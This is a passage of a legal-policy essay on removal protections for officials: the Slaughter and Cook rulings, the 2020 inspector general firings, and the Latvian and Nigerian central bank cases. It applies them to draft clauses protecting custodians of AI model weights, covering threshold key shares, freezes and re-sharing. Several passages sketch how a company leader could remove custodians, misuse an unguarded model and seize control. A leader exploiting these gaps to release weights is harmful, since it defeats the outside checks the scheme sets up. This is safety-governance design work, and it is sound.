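In January 2025 the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. Trump named a new chair on his first day in office, and the former chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. That left the commission split two to two while the Senate considered a Republican to replace her. In March Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of the three statutory grounds. He relied instead on his constitutional powers as president under Article II. Trump had nominated Slaughter himself in 2018, the Senate had confirmed her unanimously, and Joe Biden had reappointed her in 2024.

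Slaughter and Bedoya sued, though Bedoya later resigned. A district court ordered the government to let Slaughter do her job, and an appeals court refused to suspend that order, reasoning that *Humphrey's Executor* had settled the matter. The Supreme Court suspended the order in September 2025 and took the case. Slaughter spent most of the litigation out of office, despite a clause that two courts had found binding. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, 15 months after the firing, the FTC had only two members.

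### The majority and the dissent

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from Article II, which places "the executive Power" in one president, who must take care that the laws are faithfully executed. One person can't do this alone, so other officers help him. On Roberts's reading, those officers use the president's power and have none of their own. If they could use it against his wishes, Roberts reasoned, the power would no longer belong to one person, so the president must be able to remove them at will.

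Roberts found support in the first Congress, which in 1789 deleted a clause saying that the president could remove the secretary of foreign affairs. Supporters of the deletion feared that the clause would seem to grant the president a power he already had. Roberts then applied the principle to the FTC, which makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues for penalties under some 80 statutes, all of which he considered executive work. He wrote that *Humphrey's Executor* now covered only agencies with no executive power, and the Supreme Court overruled whatever else remained of it.

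Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She replied that the only removal power the Constitution mentions is impeachment, which belongs to Congress, and that Congress also creates the offices. In her account, the 1789 debate was about whether the Senate had to consent to removals and left open whether Congress could limit the grounds for them. She pointed out that the same Congress put the vice president and the chief justice, neither of whom the president could fire from those posts, on a five-member commission that managed the national debt. Presidents of both parties had later accepted for-cause clauses for 140 years.

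Sotomayor also argued that party limits and long fixed terms lose much of their force once a president can dismiss commissioners at will, as the one-party FTC had already shown. This argument applies to AI companies, though the quarrel over 1789 has little bearing on them. Even a custody scheme with staggered terms and outside appointers would have the same weakness if the leader could still dismiss custodians at will.

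Gorsuch agreed with the majority but was uneasy about the result. Congress had given independent agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed that presidents could not control them. Presidents now control the agencies, which keep those powers because the Supreme Court usually strikes out an invalid removal clause and leaves the rest of the statute in force. To take the powers back, Congress would have to pass a law that a president would probably veto. Congress could avoid this problem in any custody law by providing that the custodians' powers end if their removal protection does.

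### What the ruling left open

The decision formally covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service thinks similar clauses at other commissions are on "precarious legal footing". The National Law Review reads the ruling as already reaching the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and several others, and doubts whether limits on how many commissioners can come from one party are still enforceable.

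The majority treated the Federal Reserve as a possible exception because it descends from the early national banks, and *Trump v. Cook* upheld its governors' removal protection the same day. The majority did not decide how its ruling applies to judges on specialised bodies outside the main federal judiciary, such as the Tax Court, to "inferior officers", who work under a superior whom the president appoints, or to ordinary civil servants. Sotomayor complained that nothing in the majority's reasoning clearly limits it to the heads of agencies.

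Chemerinsky expects bankruptcy and magistrate judges to keep their protection because they assist the courts and exercise no executive power. He is less sure about judges who work inside agencies. He also says *Slaughter* "effectively overruled" *Morrison*. That seems too strong, since the majority left the removal of inferior officers undecided.

Lower courts are now dealing with these questions. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported in August 2026 that a federal appeals court would consider that autumn the firing of two immigration judges. Immigration judges decide deportation cases as employees of the Justice Department, so the case could affect many other federal workers. It could also show whether a custodian appointed at a lower level of government would be safer from removal than a commissioner.

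### Custodians created by law and by companies

*Slaughter* limits what Congress can impose on a president. It does not stop a company from promising, in its charter or in a contract, that nobody will remove its custodians without cause, because the leader of a private company has no Article II powers and a custodian who guards the company's weights under its own rules does not exercise the president's power.

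The position changes if the custodian is a federal officer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has brought the development of AGI into a single project under its control. It proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority over the project. The board would decide whether to train a model with more computing power than any before it and whether to use a finished model inside the project. Before each major stage, the technical teams would have to show that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

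For appointments, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five members of the safety board, no more than three from one party, subject to Senate confirmation, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. The section on the board has no rule for removing its members. In September 2025, when the proposal appeared, the obvious way to fill that gap would have been to copy the nuclear commission's for-cause clause. But in her dissent, Sotomayor names that commission among those likely to lose their independence.

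The board's binding authority puts it at risk. The majority suggested that bodies which only investigate and inform might not be exercising executive power. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can demand a response to its recommendations but can't make the Department of Energy accept them, so it has a better argument for protection than a board that can forbid a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse rightly rejects a purely advisory role, because a president in a hurry could ignore the advice. But a president in charge of a centralised project would be in the position of the lab leader, and after *Slaughter* could probably dismiss any member who voted no.

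| Type of custodian | Who would do the removing | Effect of *Slaughter* on a for-cause clause |
|---|---|---|
| Private, protected by the company's own rules | The company's leader or board | None |
| Private, protected because a law requires the company to do it | The company's leader or board | Not decided, but the remover is not the president |
| Federal officer who can block training or release | The president | Clause probably invalid |
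| Federal adviser who can only investigate and report | The president | Clause possibly still valid |

Congress could still slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service suggests supermajority voting rules, which on a board with a party limit would require at least one vote from the minority. As with the custodians' threshold, the law would have to require a fixed number of votes, so that firing opponents did not make approval easier. Even then, the president would only have to wait until the Senate confirmed replacements, which might not take long if the president's party controlled the Senate.

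Congress could avoid the problem by leaving the weights with private companies and requiring each company to protect its own custodians. Someone would surely challenge such a law, but the challenger could not simply rely on *Slaughter*, because no president would lose control of a subordinate.

### Accountability when the remover is a chief executive

Even if the law allows a company to protect custodians, Roberts's case for at-will removal could still be a good reason not to. The strongest version of his argument is that someone has to answer for what an organisation does, and nobody can fairly answer for decisions made by people they can't remove. Alexander Hamilton warned that when several people share executive power, they can hide their faults and blame one another, which makes it harder for the public to know whom to vote out.

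Protected officials may also be less independent than they look, and a for-cause clause makes a biased official as hard to remove as any other. Roberts argued that shielding agencies from the president often makes them more obedient to Congress. Gorsuch noted that Humphrey, the original protected expert, seems to have got his job through party loyalty and had close ties to a timber industry the FTC had recently investigated.

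Much of this applies to a company. The chief executive answers to a board of directors, the board answers to shareholders, and all of them must obey the law. If three custodians refuse to let the company restore its model after a data centre fire, customers and investors will blame the chief executive, who had no say in the decision. The custodians might be wrong about the danger, or a competitor might have bribed one of them. Nobody elected them either, and if nobody can remove them for bad judgment, they may be less accountable than anyone else at the company.

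The comparison is weakest at the top of the chain. James Madison defended presidential removal by arguing that officers would depend on the president and the president on the community. A chief executive depends at most on directors and shareholders, and some founders control enough votes to choose the directors. Most of the people a dangerous release would harm are neither directors nor shareholders. Although a president also faces elections, a term limit, courts and a separately elected Congress, three justices still thought at-will removal gave him too much power.

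Accountability also works only if people can punish a bad decision afterwards. Shareholders can replace a chief executive who launches a bad product, but they may be unable to replace one who has used an unguarded model to take control of the company, or of more than the company. Custodians exist to prevent such decisions, so the threat of later punishment is a poor substitute for them.

The chief executive's best reply is that this justifies outside control but not custodians who answer to nobody. That seems right, and a custody scheme can accommodate it. Custodians have much less power than trade commissioners, since they can release or withhold a key but can't run the company or set its policy. The scheme could record each custodian's decisions and reasons, which would meet Hamilton's worry about hidden blame. It could also let someone remove a custodian who is corrupt or careless.

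Accountability is a good reason for someone to have the power to remove custodians, but a poor reason to give that power to the leader they are supposed to be able to refuse. Giving it to one of the leader's subordinates would not help. The National Law Review points out that a president who cannot directly fire a lower official can order the head of the agency to do it, and replace the head if necessary. A chief executive could do the same with a general counsel. Whoever judges the custodians therefore needs protection from the leader too.

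## Hearings, court review and staying in office: central bank governors

Governors of the Federal Reserve still have the protection that trade commissioners lost in *Slaughter*, since a president can remove a governor only "for cause". But the removal clause does not define cause, name anyone to judge it, or specify who holds the seat during a dispute. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided five to four on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the reading that the president could decide all of this himself, which would have let him fire a governor simply by claiming cause. A for-cause clause for custodians of model weights would have the same gaps unless its drafters filled them.

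### The attempt to fire Lisa Cook

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, the year before she became a governor, she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence to get better loan terms. Less than 30 minutes later, according to the Supreme Court's account, Donald Trump called on her to resign. On 25 August he wrote to her that he had "reason to believe" she "may have made false statements", and declared her removed immediately. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history.

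The homes were a house in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and a condominium in Atlanta. Cook denies fraud. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, says she has mostly lived in the Ann Arbor house since 2005. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026) reports that he also says she told the Atlanta lender the condominium was a "vacation home" two months before a document described it as her primary residence. Prosecutors had not charged her when the Supreme Court heard the case in January 2026.

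Cook sued, and on 9 September 2025 a district judge ordered that she stay in office during the case. The judge thought "cause" covered only what an official does in office, which would exclude a 2021 mortgage, and that Cook should have had notice and a hearing. An appeals court voted two to one not to suspend the order, and the Supreme Court left it in force while it considered the matter. Cook therefore remained a governor throughout, whereas Rebecca Slaughter spent most of her case out of office.

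### Who judges the cause

The government argued that the president alone decides whether there is cause for removal. At the hearing, Justice Brett Kavanaugh summarized the government's position to its lawyer as no court review, no required process, no remedy and a very low bar for cause, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court seems likely to let Lisa Cook keep job*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, found that accepting any one of the government's three main arguments would in effect turn for-cause protection into at-will employment.

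Roberts agreed that only the president can decide to remove a governor, short of impeachment. But a court can check whether the president's reason counts as cause. The government had conceded that a court could step in if a president gave no cause. Roberts replied that a court can't tell whether a president has given a cause without working out what "cause" means. He also cited a 1615 English case in which judges reviewed a removal.

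Some of the older cases that Roberts distinguished show what to avoid when drafting a custodian's rules. In *Reagan v. United States* (1901), a statute allowed the removal of certain court officers for "causes prescribed by law", but Congress had never prescribed any, so the Supreme Court would not review the removal. A charter that allows removal "for the causes set out in company policy" would risk the same result if nobody had written the policy. In cases from New York (1860) and Colorado (1893), the statutes specified both grounds and a procedure for removal, and the courts treated the procedure as the only check. A custodian's contract that requires a board vote before removal could likewise discourage a court from examining the reasons, unless it also provides for outside review.

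### The threshold for cause, and pretexts

The government wanted "cause" to include any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, but not a mere policy disagreement. Cook wanted to limit it to ineligibility for the post and poor performance in office, meaning inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Roberts found the government's definition too lenient and Cook's too strict. He wrote that the Federal Reserve's history and role called for "a substantial threshold", which would depend partly on how serious the alleged misconduct was and how closely it was connected to the governor's duties. The main question was whether the charge showed the governor was unfit or was simply a way to get a "more congenial" replacement.

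The exception for policy disagreements in the government's definition would have protected very little. A president who dislikes a governor's votes can look for a concern about her integrity, and a determined search of most people's mortgages, tax returns and expense claims would probably find some mistake. Roberts warned that any alleged misstep, past or present, could then become "a ready pretext" for removal. Knowing this would weigh on the governor when she voted. A custodian considering a release request would feel the same pressure if the lab leader could search for old errors and judge how serious they were.

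Trump told reporters that Cook was "an automatic no vote" on lowering interest rates, according to *Trump Convenes a Handpicked Panel to Manufacture a Case Against Fed Governor* in The UnPopulist, an opinion site strongly critical of him. His policy complaint is why he should not be the one to judge the mortgage charge against her, though it doesn't prove that the charge is false.

Roberts declined to define cause for removal fully and accepted that some cases would be close. A custodian's removal clause can be more precise because the job is much narrower than a governor's.

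### Notice, and who keeps the seat during the case

The majority decided the case on the narrower ground that Trump had not followed the required procedure. The Supreme Court had stated in 1901 and 1903 that an officer with a fixed term must receive notice and a hearing before removal. Roberts concluded that Congress had relied on this rule when it created the Federal Reserve in 1913. At a minimum, Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, and a social media post telling her to resign did not meet that standard.

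The required procedure is light. A governor has no right to a trial or a meeting with the president, and an exchange of documents can be enough. At the January hearing, Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined Trump meeting Cook at the White House, showing her the evidence and listening to her answer. "It just wouldn't be that big of a deal," she said. She was probably right, but such a light requirement gives weak protection, since a president can listen to a governor and still fire them.

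A fixed term alone does not guarantee a hearing. Roberts explained in a footnote that if an officeholder can be removed at will, the term's end date sets only the longest time the person may serve. A custodian appointed "for five years", with no limit on removal, could lose the post on the first day.

For custodians of model weights, the most useful part of the ruling concerns who holds the seat during the case. The government argued that a court could only wait until the case ended and perhaps award back pay. Roberts answered that this would let a president keep a governor out for very long periods without substantial cause. A court can instead order that she stay in office during the case if she meets the ordinary conditions for a preliminary injunction, which include showing that she will probably win.

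Other officials have had mixed results when trying to stay in office while challenging their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Supreme Court let Trump keep Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board out of their jobs while they sued. It thought the government faced a greater risk of harm if a removed officer kept using executive power than a wrongly removed officer faced if kept out. But it left in place an order that allowed Shira Perlmutter to remain Register of Copyrights.

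If a court compared harms in this way for a weight custodian, the custodian should usually stay. If the custodian wrongly refuses a release, later decisions can correct the delay. But if a replacement helps to release the key, the leader can copy the decrypted weights, and no court can recover the copies. Cook's injunction was fast for litigation, but it came 15 days after Trump's letter, and a leader with a successor ready could have used the key by then. A removal should therefore take effect only after a judge approves it, so that the custodian does not have to win an injunction to stay in office.

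### The dissents and the open questions

Justice Clarence Thomas rejected nearly all of the majority's reasoning. He read "for cause" as requiring the president to have a cause and little more, and thought the mortgage allegation was enough. He also denied that courts could reinstate an officer during a lawsuit. If the Court was going to consider whether the protection was constitutional, he would have struck it down under *Slaughter*.

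The other three dissenters objected mainly to how much the majority had decided. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Neil Gorsuch, criticised the majority for resolving new and complicated questions on an undeveloped record. Barrett thought the constitutional status of the Federal Reserve was outside the case and saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. The majority replied that leaving the bank's status in doubt could harm the economy, and that it had spent months on the case.

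The dissenters had a point about the thin record, which did not even include the mortgage documents. But thin evidence is also a reason to leave an official in office until someone has tested the charge, so that whoever tests it can still decide whether the official should stay.

The majority did not decide whether Cook had done what Pulte alleged or whether it would amount to cause. The district judge's view that conduct before taking office can never count as cause also remains unsettled. The majority's only constitutional ruling, that the protection is valid, rests on the independence of the early national banks, a history that would not easily support protection for any other office.

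Roberts noted that the injunction did not stop Trump from trying again to remove Lisa Cook if he gave proper notice. Jefferson Public Radio's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) reports that Trump called the ruling "strictly procedural" and promised to act immediately.

### A hearing before the president's own appointees

The White House wrote to Cook on 5 August 2026 that Trump was considering removing her, and gave her three weeks to respond. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook pushes back on Trump firing threat* quotes the letter's claim of "a distinct nexus" between care in financial matters and a governor's duties. That claim closely follows the test Roberts had set out. The White House also wrote that Cook had offered the Atlanta condominium for rent and disclosed no rental income. Lowell replied by the deadline that Cook had never rented it out, and that the "primary"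 label was an unintentional mistake on a form the lender supplied.

On 7 October Trump announced a committee to investigate. Its members are Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, the acting head of the Office of Government Ethics. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the committee must make findings of fact and law and recommend whether there is cause. It has the same name as the "committee of inquiry" that President Taft once convened, which Roberts had mentioned as an example of more procedure than the law requires.

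All three owe their positions to Trump, and according to The UnPopulist, Hassett had already said that the president had cause to fire Cook. In October, ABC News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026) reported that her lawyers had called the panel "demonstrably biased". In November the lawyers announced that she would not attend the closed hearing, by then set for 14 December. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened to draw adverse inferences if she stayed away.

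The lawsuit has meanwhile gone back to the lower courts, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump mounts new bid to oust Fed Governor Lisa Cook*. By mid-November, no lower-court ruling had been reported on whether Cook's mortgages amount to cause for removal, and she was still a governor.

If the courts accept this committee as a fair hearing, the notice requirement will only have delayed Trump by a few months and added some paperwork. Cook's protection would then depend on the court that reviews the committee's conclusion. A lab leader could set up a similar process, with written charges and a hearing before an ethics committee of senior staff. This would slow the leader down and create a record that might expose a pretext, but it would leave the decision with people whose careers depend on the leader.

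### Latvia: a ban on working counts as removal

Under the statute of the European Central Bank (ECB), which has the force of a treaty, a national central bank governor in the European Union can be removed only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions required to do the job. Either the governor or the ECB's Governing Council can challenge a removal before the EU's Court of Justice. The six members of the ECB's Executive Board have stronger protection because no government can remove them. Only the Court of Justice can compulsorily retire a member, at the request of the Governing Council or the Executive Board.

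In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau detained the country's central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of taking a bribe. It released him after two days but banned him from performing his duties. Latvia argued that the ban was not a removal, because he kept his title and the ban was a provisional step in a criminal investigation. Rimšēvičs and the ECB both took Latvia to the Court of Justice.

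The judges ruled on 26 February 2019 that the ban counted as relieving Rimšēvičs of office, because a government could otherwise avoid the limits on removal by leaving a governor with a title and no work. They added that a temporary ban can be especially effective as pressure, since the authorities can lift it depending on how the governor behaves. They annulled the ban because Latvia had not shown sufficient indications of serious misconduct to justify it, but did not decide whether he was guilty of bribery.

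Rimšēvičs went back to work after being barred for a year, and served the rest of his term, which ended that December. The judges recognised that barring him was a disguised removal, but their judgment would have come far too late to protect a set of encrypted weights.

A Latvian trial court convicted the governor of bribery in 2023, and he appealed. The 2019 judgment had not stopped the prosecution, and Latvia could have justified the ban by producing enough evidence. Still, strict protection will sometimes keep a guilty person in office for longer. A custody scheme can tolerate this risk better than most institutions can, because a corrupt custodian still needs two others to release the key. Leaving one bad custodian in place for a few months seems less dangerous than letting the leader remove custodians on suspicion.

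### Nigeria: a suspension that outlasted the term

Nigerian law allowed the president to remove the central bank governor only with the support of two-thirds of the Senate. In early 2014 the governor, Lamido Sanusi, was publicly accusing the state oil company of failing to hand over billions of dollars in revenue. On 20 February President Goodluck Jonathan suspended him without asking for the Senate's approval, citing financial recklessness and misconduct, and named a deputy governor, Sarah Alade, as acting governor.

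Sanusi denied wrongdoing and sued, with less than four months left in his five-year term. In May a federal court ruled that it lacked jurisdiction because the case was an employment dispute and belonged in a different court. The term ended in June, and Godwin Emefiele, whom the Senate had already confirmed as the next governor, took over. Jonathan had put someone else in charge of the bank without formally removing Sanusi. Nine years later President Bola Tinubu suspended Emefiele and appointed an acting governor.

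| Official | What the authorities did | Position during the court case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa Cook, United States | Declared her removed, August 2025 | In office under a court order | Supreme Court kept the order in place; case continues |
| Rebecca Slaughter, United States | Fired her, March 2025 | Mostly out of office | Supreme Court upheld the firing |
| Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, Latvia | Barred him from his duties, February 2018 | Barred for a year | Court of Justice annulled the ban |
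| Lamido Sanusi, Nigeria | Suspended him, February 2014 | Suspended | Court declined to rule; term ran out |

Cook was the only one of the four who kept working for most of the dispute, and she needed a quick injunction to do so. Suspension is particularly tempting to someone who wants to remove an official because it sounds mild and temporary, like the administrative leave that presidents have imposed on inspectors general.

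### A removal clause for custodians

A clause for the five custodians could close these gaps in a few sentences. The numbers below are only suggestions.

1. Only the removal panel may remove a custodian, and only for losing or disclosing a key share through serious carelessness; taking money or another benefit from anyone with an interest in a release; failing to answer three release requests in a row; or an illness or injury likely to prevent the work for more than six months.
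2. An honest decision to release the key or to refuse is never a ground for removal, and the panel may not treat such a decision by itself as evidence of another ground.
3. The panel consists of three retired judges named in the charter, with named reserves in a fixed order. The company and its leader may not dismiss them, replace them or choose which of them sit.
4. Whoever brings a charge must give it to the custodian in writing, with the ground, the alleged facts and all the evidence. The custodian has 21 days to answer. The panel must rule within 60 days after that, or the charge lapses.
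5. Until the panel has ruled against the custodian in writing, the custodian keeps the seat, the key share and the pay, and nobody may appoint a successor or issue another share for that seat. Any other removal or suspension has no effect.

The grounds are narrower than "cause" in Cook's case. They don't cover an old mortgage application, because it has little to do with keeping a share safe. Whoever appoints the custodians should investigate their finances beforehand. These grounds would protect a custodian convicted of fraud in private life, and a leader might object to that. But the custodian would still face removal for taking a bribe or for missing three requests while in prison, and the other four would know about the conviction. The drafters could add serious crimes of dishonesty as a ground if they required a conviction rather than an allegation, but even that would be risky in a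 country where the leader has influence over prosecutors.

The second paragraph has to allow for bribery. A custodian who approves a release after receiving a large payment has not made an honest decision, and the panel must be able to look at the payment. But the panel should not be able to infer corruption just from a refusal it finds unreasonable.

The panel faces a harder case when a charge is true but the leader brought it only because the custodian refused. Roberts asked whether a charge shows real unfitness or serves to obtain a friendlier replacement, and sometimes it does both. The panel should still remove a custodian who has sold a vote, whatever the leader's motive. But it should examine the evidence more closely when the motive is suspect, and a leader's "reason to believe" should never be enough. The leader also has less to gain from such a charge if someone outside the company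 chooses the successor.

The 21 days match the time the White House gave Cook in August 2026. Letting a charge lapse prevents a slow panel from leaving a custodian under threat for years, but it could reward a custodian who obstructs the hearing. The rules could allow the panel one short extension for obstruction. The panel should also refuse to hear the same charge again without new evidence, or the leader could wear a custodian down with repeated hearings.

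The fifth paragraph is the most important. Cook had to rely on a judge's willingness to issue an injunction, and the rules that protected her come from the law of public office. A private custodian cannot assume that a court would apply those rules to a contract with a company. The contract should therefore state that the custodian remains in place, and the people who issue key shares should refuse to issue a new share without the panel's written judgment.

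### Freezing a compromised custodian's share

Keeping a custodian in place until a court rules would be reckless in some emergencies. A kidnapper might be coercing the custodian, a thief might have stolen the device that holds the custodian's share, or the custodian might be in a coma. If the ruling took as long as 81 days, an attacker could collect two more shares in the meantime.

The rules should allow a custodian's share to be frozen but not replaced. The machine that combines the shares would reject the frozen one, and nobody else would receive it or a substitute. The threshold would stay at three, so releasing the weights would still require three of the other four custodians.

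This makes a freeze almost useless to a leader who wants the weights. Suppose two custodians agree to a release and three refuse. Freezing any or all of the refusers still leaves the leader with only two of the three shares needed. The leader would need an acting replacement to supply the third.

A freeze can still be misused to block a release. If any two custodians could freeze a colleague's share, two opponents of a release could block it by freezing one of its three supporters, leaving only two, even though blocking a release normally takes three refusals. Letting any three of the other custodians order a freeze avoids this, because three custodians can already block a release by refusing. The panel should also be able to order a freeze, with one member on call who can act within hours. The leader could bring evidence to that member but could not order a freeze.

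The emergency exception could then form a sixth paragraph:

6. Any three other custodians, or any member of the panel, may freeze a key share for up to 14 days if there is evidence that the custodian cannot act freely or that someone else has gained control of the share. The full panel may extend the freeze to 90 days in total if it finds sufficient indications that this is true. A frozen share does not count towards a release, the threshold does not change, and nobody may transfer, copy or replace the share. The custodian keeps the seat and the right to be heard. Nobody may order another freeze on the same facts.

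The standard of "sufficient indications" from the Rimšēvičs judgment requires more than an accusation but less than proof of guilt, which would be unrealistic within days. In an interim order of July 2018, the Court of Justice also required Latvia to let Rimšēvičs name an alternate to fill the country's empty place on the ECB's Governing Council. Custodians should not copy this arrangement, because an attacker could use threats to force a custodian to name the attacker's choice.

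When the freeze ends, the custodian can use the share again unless the panel has removed them. A custodian who is still in a coma after 90 days would lose the seat under the illness ground, and the outside appointers would fill it as usual. If the panel has evidence on the ninetieth day that an attacker still controls the share, but the custodian has done nothing wrong, the share should stay out of use and the key should be re-shared, which means issuing new shares of the same key that do not work with the stolen one. The custodian would keep the seat and receive a new share once it was safe to hold one.

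Re-sharing may be needed much earlier if a thief has copied the share. A freeze works only on the official machine, so someone with the encrypted files and three old shares could still combine the shares elsewhere. During the freeze, the other custodians should be able to re-share among themselves and then destroy their old shares. The affected seat would have no share, and the threshold would stay at three.

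Frozen shares would obstruct a release just as empty seats do, so three freezes at once would lock the company out of its weights. If its leader then asks for emergency replacements, the company should still have to wait until the panel lifts a freeze or the outside appointers fill a seat that the panel has declared vacant. Unfreezing the shares could give an attacker the key if the three custodians really have been compromised, and if they have not, the leader may have invented the emergency.

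## Notice and stated reasons: the inspector general firings of 2020 and 2025

Lisa Cook could ask a court whether the president had cause to remove her, but an inspector general cannot, because the Inspector General Act of 1978 only requires the president to notify Congress before a removal and explain it. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) places this rule between removal without limits and removal only for cause. It is the weakest protection among the three offices and the one a company would most readily accept, since a lab leader would only have to wait a month before removing a custodian and disclose the reasons.

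### What a month's notice can do

Inspectors general report to the head of their department and to Congress. The statute (GovInfo, *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*) gives the head general supervision over the inspector but forbids the head to block an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. An administration that wants to stop an inquiry therefore has a strong motive to replace the inspector.

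The 1978 law required the president to give Congress reasons for removing an inspector general, and in 2008 Congress required the president to give them 30 days before the removal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the delay lets Congress assess how the removal will affect ongoing investigations and gives the outgoing inspector time for an orderly handover. Publicity should also make removals politically harder, because the president must give a written reason that anyone can compare with what the inspector was investigating. But Congress cannot reject the reason. It can hold hearings, delay nominees or cut budgets, and much of that requires a majority willing to oppose the president.

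Ronald Reagan removed all 15 inspectors general on the day he took office in 1981. Members of both parties objected, and he renominated five of them. L. H. Fountain, who chaired the House committee responsible, thought the removals did the most damage by giving the impression that inspectors general were ordinary political appointees who leave with each administration. Later presidents kept the inspectors general they inherited when they took office, a custom that lasted until 2025. The custom existed for 27 years before the 30-day notice rule, so the rule can't be the main explanation for it.

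The Congressional Research Service lists only four Senate-confirmed inspectors general whom presidents removed between 2008 and the end of 2024. The duty to explain removals in writing may have discouraged others, but the list cannot show this because it omits removals that presidents considered but did not carry out.

### Six weeks in 2020

Michael Atkinson was inspector general of the US intelligence community, which includes the CIA and other spy agencies. In August 2019 he received a whistleblower's complaint that Donald Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Atkinson judged it credible and urgent, and told Congress that it existed. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February. On the evening of Friday 3 April 2020, Trump wrote to the congressional intelligence committees that he would remove Atkinson in 30 days because he no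 longer had the fullest confidence in him. The letter gave no more specific reason, but the next day Trump complained to reporters about how Atkinson had handled the whistleblower's complaint. The administration had already put Atkinson on leave, and Thomas Monheim, a career intelligence lawyer, became acting inspector general.

Four days after that letter, Trump replaced Glenn Fine, who had been acting inspector general of the Defense Department for more than four years. Trump gave the acting post to Sean O'Donnell, who kept his job as inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency. A council of inspectors general had just chosen Fine to chair the committee overseeing more than $2 trillion in pandemic relief. Only a serving inspector general, confirmed or acting, could hold the chair, so Fine lost it without anyone dismissing him from it. He went back to being a deputy and resigned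 within two months.

Christi Grimm was running the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services as its principal deputy. On 6 April her office published a survey of 323 hospitals, which reported severe shortages of coronavirus tests and protective equipment. Trump attacked the report on Twitter, and on 1 May he announced Jason Weida as his nominee for the vacant post. The Senate never confirmed Weida, so Grimm stayed. Biden later nominated her for the permanent job, and the Senate confirmed her in 2022. The need for the Senate's consent gave her protection that the notice rule could not have given.

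Steve Linick had been the State Department's inspector general since 2013. His office was examining whether Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, and his wife had used department staff for private errands. It was also reviewing Pompeo's use of an emergency declaration to bypass Congress on arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. On 15 May, another Friday evening, Trump notified Congress that he was removing Linick, in a letter that closely resembled the one about Atkinson. Trump said Pompeo had asked for the removal, and Pompeo denied that it was retaliation. Like Atkinson, Linick went on leave immediately. Stephen Akard, who ran the State Department's Office of Foreign Missions, became acting inspector general.

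That same day Trump replaced Mitch Behm, a deputy serving as acting inspector general at the Department of Transportation. House Democrats said Behm's office had been investigating whether the transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, had favoured Kentucky, the state her husband represented in the Senate. Behm's replacement, Howard Elliott, kept his job as head of the department's pipeline safety agency.

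| Official | Status | Date of Trump's move, 2020 | Notice to Congress | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Atkinson, intelligence community | Confirmed | 3 April | 30 days, citing lost confidence | Thomas Monheim, intelligence lawyer |
| Glenn Fine, Defense | Acting | 7 April | Not required | Sean O'Donnell, inspector general of another agency |
| Christi Grimm, Health and Human Services | Principal deputy in charge | 1 May | Not required | Nominee never confirmed |
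| Steve Linick, State | Confirmed | 15 May | 30 days, citing lost confidence | Stephen Akard, State Department official |
| Mitch Behm, Transportation | Acting | 15 May | Not required | Howard Elliott, Transportation Department official |

Only Atkinson and Linick lost a permanent office. Fine and Behm lost temporary duties and could return to being deputies, so they were displaced rather than removed. That distinction makes sense for pay and rank, but much less for oversight, because in both cases the president chooses who supervises the investigations. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* found no express restriction on replacing acting officials, so an administration can avoid the notice rule by leaving a post vacant and relying on acting officials.

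### How leave and acting officials emptied the notice period

Atkinson and Linick each had 30 days left in office, but because they were on leave, neither could finish an investigation, brief a successor properly or look at a file. There was a precedent in 2009, when Barack Obama notified Congress that he would remove Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of the agency that runs national volunteer programmes, and Walpin went on paid leave immediately. Walpin sued, and in 2011 a federal appeals court declined to treat the leave as an immediate removal.

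The statute gave Walpin little help because it expressly allowed any lawful "personnel action" other than removal or transfer. The European Court of Justice, by contrast, treated Latvia's decision to bar its central bank governor from his duties as a removal. An American judge raised a similar concern about paid leave in March 2025. Judge William Alsup, who had ordered six departments to reinstate dismissed probationary employees, warned that putting them on paid leave would not be enough because it "would not restore the services" his order was meant to restore (Michigan Public, 2025). The government replied that leave was only a first step. However, Alsup was enforcing his own order, and Atkinson and Linick had no such order to enforce.

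The choice of acting inspectors did more damage than the leave. The Vacancies Act, the general law on temporary appointments, let a president fill an inspector's post with an official the Senate had confirmed for another job, even one in the department under inspection. Akard answered to Pompeo in his regular post and took charge of an office that was investigating Pompeo. Elliott became acting inspector general of a department in which he ran an agency. Either man could recuse himself from a particular inquiry, but he would return to his old boss when the temporary job ended.

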